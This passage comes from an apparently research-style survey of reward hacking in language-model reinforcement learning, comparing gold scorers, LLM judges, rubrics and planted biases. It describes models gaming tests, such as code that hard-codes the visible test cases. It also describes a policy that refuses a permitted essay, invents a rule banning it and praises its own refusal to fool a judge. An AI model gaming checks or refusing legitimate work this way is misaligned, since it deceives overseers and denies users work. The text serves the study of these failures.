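They then added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning the models on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks, which pass the test too. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning pushed the hacking rates of two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to between 80% and 90% during training and above 96% in the final evaluation. Their correctness fell as hacking increased, so this was over-optimisation and not just a widening gap. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but hardly hacked.

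The researchers also used the ground truth to remove the hacks from the worked solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the final model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The prompt may have encouraged hacking, because the model is asked for edited versions of both files and told it will be rewarded only if the test passes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a few bad examples change a model than of how often models hack in ordinary use.

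### Why exact truth covers only checkable tasks

Khalifa and colleagues explain that such an experiment needs a task where the proxy score can differ from the true score, but a program can still compute both. Ordinary mathematics training doesn't meet the first condition, because the proxy already compares the model's answer with the known one. Large programming projects offer plenty of loopholes, but judging whether the code does what someone wanted takes a lot of work. No program can compute the true score for an essay or medical advice.

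The researchers ran into this limit when they tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be a hack or a genuine mistake. For example, one model hacked a problem that asked for a function to add up squares. Its function returned the right totals for the two lists in the visible tests and 0 for everything else. The same model made a genuine mistake on another problem, where it used a sensible general method but missed a boundary case.

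To identify hacks, the researchers used GPT-5-nano as a judge. It agreed with human annotators on 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share the judge classified as hacks rose from 4% to 41%. That 41% depends on its classification of each program, unlike the 96% on the arithmetic task.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses different gold scorers for different tasks. In one task, Biddulph and Carroll added a hint towards a wrong answer to half of a set of multiple-choice questions and rewarded the model for following it. The answer key was the gold scorer. Another task asked the model to link two words through common phrases and criticise its own solution. This task had no answer key, so the "true" reward was the average of two LLM judges'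 scores.

An answer key can also serve as the gold scorer outside arithmetic. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 320 new ones. The proxy score rose during training, but accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and improved on only four. Its answers also became longer and gained more citations and legal jargon. The key shows that the final answers got worse, just as known answers exposed persuasive but wrong responses in Wen and colleagues' experiments. However, it can't be used to grade the legal reasoning behind a correct answer.

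### A stronger judge outside the loop

For open-ended tasks, developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. For example, one criterion for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury, is that the response gives the peak age as two to three years. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

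Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way on medical prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the proxy. Every 20 training steps, the policy answered 1,000 separate prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. Both GPT-4o-mini and the gold scorer, Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training response.

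Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

Most of that growth came from the rising proxy score. Between steps 400 and 600, the gold score averaged 28.2%, only 3 points below its peak, and measuring from the highest point on a noisy curve exaggerates the fall. A second experiment, on science prompts, is more convincing because the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, so unfinished answers may account for part of this fall.

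The two judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 41.5% of all the medical criteria as met when Sonnet did not, and Sonnet marked 2.5% as met when GPT-4o-mini did not.

The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the policy can't rely on any single criterion. Leaving out about half raised the average late gold score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The medical gain could be chance, because nearly every configuration had only one run, and when the researchers repeated a medical run with a smaller model, the two late gold scores differed by 3.1 points.

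### Can a biased judge cause the fall?

Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the gap rather than its size, and they don't treat Sonnet's scores as the truth. They argue that a fixed bias in the judge would shift every gold score by the same amount, so it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

Write *q* for the average quality of the policy's responses and *b* for the gold judge's average bias on them. The gold score is *g* = *q* + *b*, so between two points in training

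$$\Delta g=\Delta q+\Delta b.$$

If the bias is the same for every response, Δ*b* is zero and the argument holds. For example, if the judge marks everything 0.10 too low, a fall in quality from 0.50 to 0.45 appears as a fall from 0.40 to 0.35, which is still 0.05. Some of the original 29-point gap may likewise come only from Sonnet scoring strictly or GPT-4o-mini scoring leniently, which wouldn't affect the conclusion.

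The argument fails if the bias depends on the kind of response. Suppose the gold judge subtracts 0.15 from any answer written as lists under headings, whatever its content, and the proxy judge adds 0.20 to the same answers. The policy starts by writing plain paragraphs and gradually switches to lists, while the quality of its answers stays the same.

| Share of answers in list style | Quality | Gold score | Proxy score |
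|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The gold score falls and the proxy score rises, just as in real over-optimisation. The judge applies the same rule throughout, but the rule affects more and more answers. Keeping the judge unchanged is therefore not enough. Its average bias also has to stay the same, even though training is meant to change the policy.

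Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they made two further checks. In the first, they compared individual criteria at step 600. On science, dropout helped two to three times as much with criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact as with generic ones. This suggests that ordinary training had mainly damaged the substance of the answers, since we might expect a judge biased against a format to give lower scores on every criterion. But Sonnet supplied these verdicts too, and it may be worse at recognising substance in an unfamiliar format.

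The second check was to look at the answers, which late in ordinary training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A list of placeholders is a bad answer by almost any standard, and this evidence doesn't depend on Sonnet. A real decline is therefore the likelier explanation, especially for science, but neither check shows how much of the measured fall was real.

A more direct test would change the style but keep the content the same. Wang and colleagues did something similar, removing one habit at a time from the policy's responses, such as formatting or a closing summary, and rescoring them with their gold reward models. In most of their experiments, the gold reward models rewarded closing summaries more than the proxies did, so gold scorers can have stylistic biases too. In the example above, removing the headings and lists would raise the gold score by 0.15 and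 expose the bias.

### When the gold judge is fooled

A bias that grows during training can also hide a decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and to label the training data for smaller judges, which then trained the policies. The gold score eventually fell, as usual, when the smaller judges answered immediately, but it kept rising when they reasoned first. That rise was fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

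The researchers then read the responses of one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, wrote a marker suggesting the response had ended, and added a note praising the refusal. It also invented a rule that banned such essays. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The strategy still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it.

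The trick also worked on a second judge, though a person reading a handful of the responses would have noticed it. With GPT-4.1 judging, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2. Both judges came from OpenAI, which may have made them vulnerable to the same trick.

The smaller judges had been trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. When the researchers skipped the training on reasoning, the gold score fell as usual, so that training had probably passed on some of the gold judge's weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini had not been trained to copy Sonnet, which makes this failure less likely in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The risk is greater when the two judges are closely related. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, used GPT-OSS-20B as one of its training judges and graded the results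 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Several judges and one rubric

Using several gold judges makes the result less dependent on one judge's biases. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong only if all three gold judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits on medical prompts rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A bias against lists could have produced the rise only if all three gold judges shared it.

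The panel had a different weakness because its judges applied the same rubric as the proxy, so they were unlikely to detect what the rubric left out. After the model was trained with the stronger judge, the three gold judges preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

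Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing on prompts with different rubrics. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar, milder imbalance in HealthBench, where 76% of the weight rewards inclusion.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

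### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also study exploitation without first deciding which responses are good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a bias in the reward and watched whether the policy found it. One LLM judge graded each response against a rubric, which gave the "clean" score. A second judge looked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the proxy added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it appeared:

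$$\text{proxy}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

The average gap is therefore half the share of responses in which the second judge detects the feature. If 60% of responses contain self-praise, the gap is 0.30, and all of it comes from the planted bias.

The researchers planted four biases, towards particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began at step 68 in the fastest run and step 478 in the slowest. The self-praise bias took longest to exploit on both datasets. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in poor responses than in good ones, so learning to do the task well did little to encourage it.

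These starting points are approximate. The researchers looked for the first step at which both the gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. For the format bias, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the researchers caution against treating the starting points as human ground truth.

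Even so, they let researchers test methods for detecting exploitation. An LLM agent that saw the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy scores, but not the planted bonus, found exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately both missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

The clean score is "unbiased" only in that it has no added bonus. If the underlying judge favours long answers, that preference raises the clean and proxy scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. For separate evidence of harm, the researchers used IFBench, which tests whether models follow verifiable instructions. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

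The bonus was also large, since the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as success. A judge's natural biases may be weaker and harder to separate. A bonus of 0.3 or 1.0 changed how soon exploitation began, but biases that correlated with good responses were still exploited first.

### The designs compared

| Gold scorer | Source of truth | What researchers can measure | What stays unseen |
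|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | A trained model's scores, by stipulation | The full gold curve and the proxy-gold gap | Errors shared with the proxy, and all label error |
| Built task, as in Khalifa and colleagues | A program that checks the original problem | The exact share of responses that earn the reward without solving the task | Quality that no program can check, and loopholes outside the task |
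| One stronger judge, as in Yang and colleagues | Another developer's model, applying a rubric | Whether the two scores diverge, and on which criteria | Biases that grow as the policy changes, and anything the rubric omits |
| Panel of judges, as in Mahmoud and colleagues | Agreement among three developers' models | The share of new credits that every judge rejects | Errors that all three share, and the rubric's omissions unless they also judge without it |
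| Planted bias, as in Wang, Hao and colleagues | The bonus that the researchers added | How much reward comes from the planted feature, and roughly when exploitation begins | The underlying judge's own biases |
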